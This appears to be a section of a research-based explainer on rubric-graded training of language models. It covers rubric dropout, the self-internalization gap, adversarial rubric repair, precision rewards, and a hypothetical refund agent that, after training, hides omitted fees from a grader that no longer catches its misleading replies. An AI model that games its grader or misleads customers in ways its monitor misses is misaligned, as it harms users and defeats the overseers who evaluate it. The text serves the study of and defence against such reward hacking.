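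Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). The researchers therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a block, which raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the largest science runs, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The run without dropout peaked at 67.5%, while the dropout run averaged 57.4% late in training, so stopping the first run at its peak would have worked better than continuing with dropout. But finding that peak required a judge that cost 20 times as much to use as the grader.

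Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper stopping signal, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, have it write answers, and then calculate how likely the same model would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The average is over the word fragments that make up the answers. If the typical probability of a fragment is 40% with the rubric and 30% without it, the gap is log(0.30/0.40), or −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 36%, the gap narrows to −0.11, so the model now writes more of what it would write if it saw the rubric. Developers can stop training when the gap stops narrowing.

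In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak grader's own score was highest at or near the end of training, so it didn't show when the panel's score peaked. Measuring the gap requires no outside judge, but it can't reveal flaws in the rubric. The gap compares the model's normal answers with answers written to satisfy the rubric, so if the rubric rewards rambling, a model that learns to ramble will appear to be improving. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they don't know how much the result varies between runs.

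RubricArmor instead tries to falsify the oracle, which here is the rubric, and repairs it before training begins. One model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion, and a separate judge confirms that the answer is bad. Another model then revises the rubric until the answer fails, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. For a question about the capital of France, one bad answer named Paris but placed it in Asia. It got full marks because the original rubric checked only the name of the capital.

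In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics without repair. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing out actual bad answers. Models trained on the repaired rubrics had the best results on 13 of 15 measures.

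The repaired rubrics were still wrong about nearly a quarter of the pairs, and if the judge that confirms bad answers makes a mistake, that mistake can end up in the rubric. Seven attacks are also few compared with what a model can try during training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the model could write 80 answers to each question and apply what it learned from one question to the next.

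Another remedy is to penalize unnecessary content. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model both for covering the rubric and for precision, the share of its sentences that are necessary and correct. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. With equal weights, an answer with 90% coverage and 30% precision scores 0.45, while one with 70% coverage and 80% precision scores 0.75. On medical questions, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 68.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for a model trained on coverage alone. The grader is again the weak point, because its labels for which sentences were necessary agreed only moderately with those of stronger models.

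### Searching and training leave opposite errors

A wrongly credited criterion is a false positive in studies of grading, but a false negative for a tester looking for violations, because the grader has missed a fault. This difference matters when developers use the same oracle to train and test an agent.

A search for violations keeps whatever the oracle flags, so false positives accumulate in its results, as in the jailbreak searches whose flagged answers were mostly harmless. Training instead rewards whatever the oracle passes, so it can remove the violations the oracle catches and leave the ones it misses.

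Suppose the refund agent misleads customers in 100 of 1,000 conversations. In 80 of them it invents a deadline, which the grader catches, and in 20 it leaves out a fee, which the grader misses. The airline then trains the agent against this grader. The agent stops inventing deadlines, but it now leaves out a fee in 50 conversations, perhaps because the grader also rewards cheerful replies.

| | Before training | After training |
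|---|---|---|
| Misleading conversations | 100 | 50 |
| Caught by the grader | 80 | 0 |
| Missed by the grader | 20 | 50 |

The agent has improved, but a test with the same grader would find no real violations. The grader hasn't changed, yet the share of misleading conversations it catches has dropped from 80% to zero. Correcting the result for the grader's known error rates wouldn't help, because the airline measured those rates before training. If the airline now runs a search guided by this grader, every conversation the search flags will be a false positive.

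The studies directly support the claim about training. At step 600 of Yang, Guo and colleagues' largest ordinary medical run, the training grader gave credit that the stronger judge denied on 41.5% of criteria, and denied credit that the stronger judge gave on only 2.5%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to testing what happens when developers reuse the training oracle. It graded the trained model with a judge from the same family as the training grader and with an unrelated one. Both found that the answers had become worse, but the related judge found a smaller loss. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training, and nearly half afterward, the related judge passed answers that the unrelated judge failed.

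Extending these findings to violations such as deception is an inference. The studies mostly measured whether answers contained what a rubric required, not whether a model did something forbidden. They used fairly small models and usually relied on other language models to judge which credits were wrong. None of them trained a model against an oracle and then used the same oracle to search that model for violations. The mechanism doesn't depend on the subject matter, so the effect should carry over, but these figures don't show how large it would be.

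The airline should test with a grader that was not used in training. HarmBench provides separate classifiers for development and final testing for a similar reason. But a new grader that uses the old rubric will also miss whatever the rubric leaves out, and different graders can share the same weaknesses. The airline should therefore also keep some criteria out of training and have people read conversations that the grader passed. If 5% of those conversations are misleading, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one.
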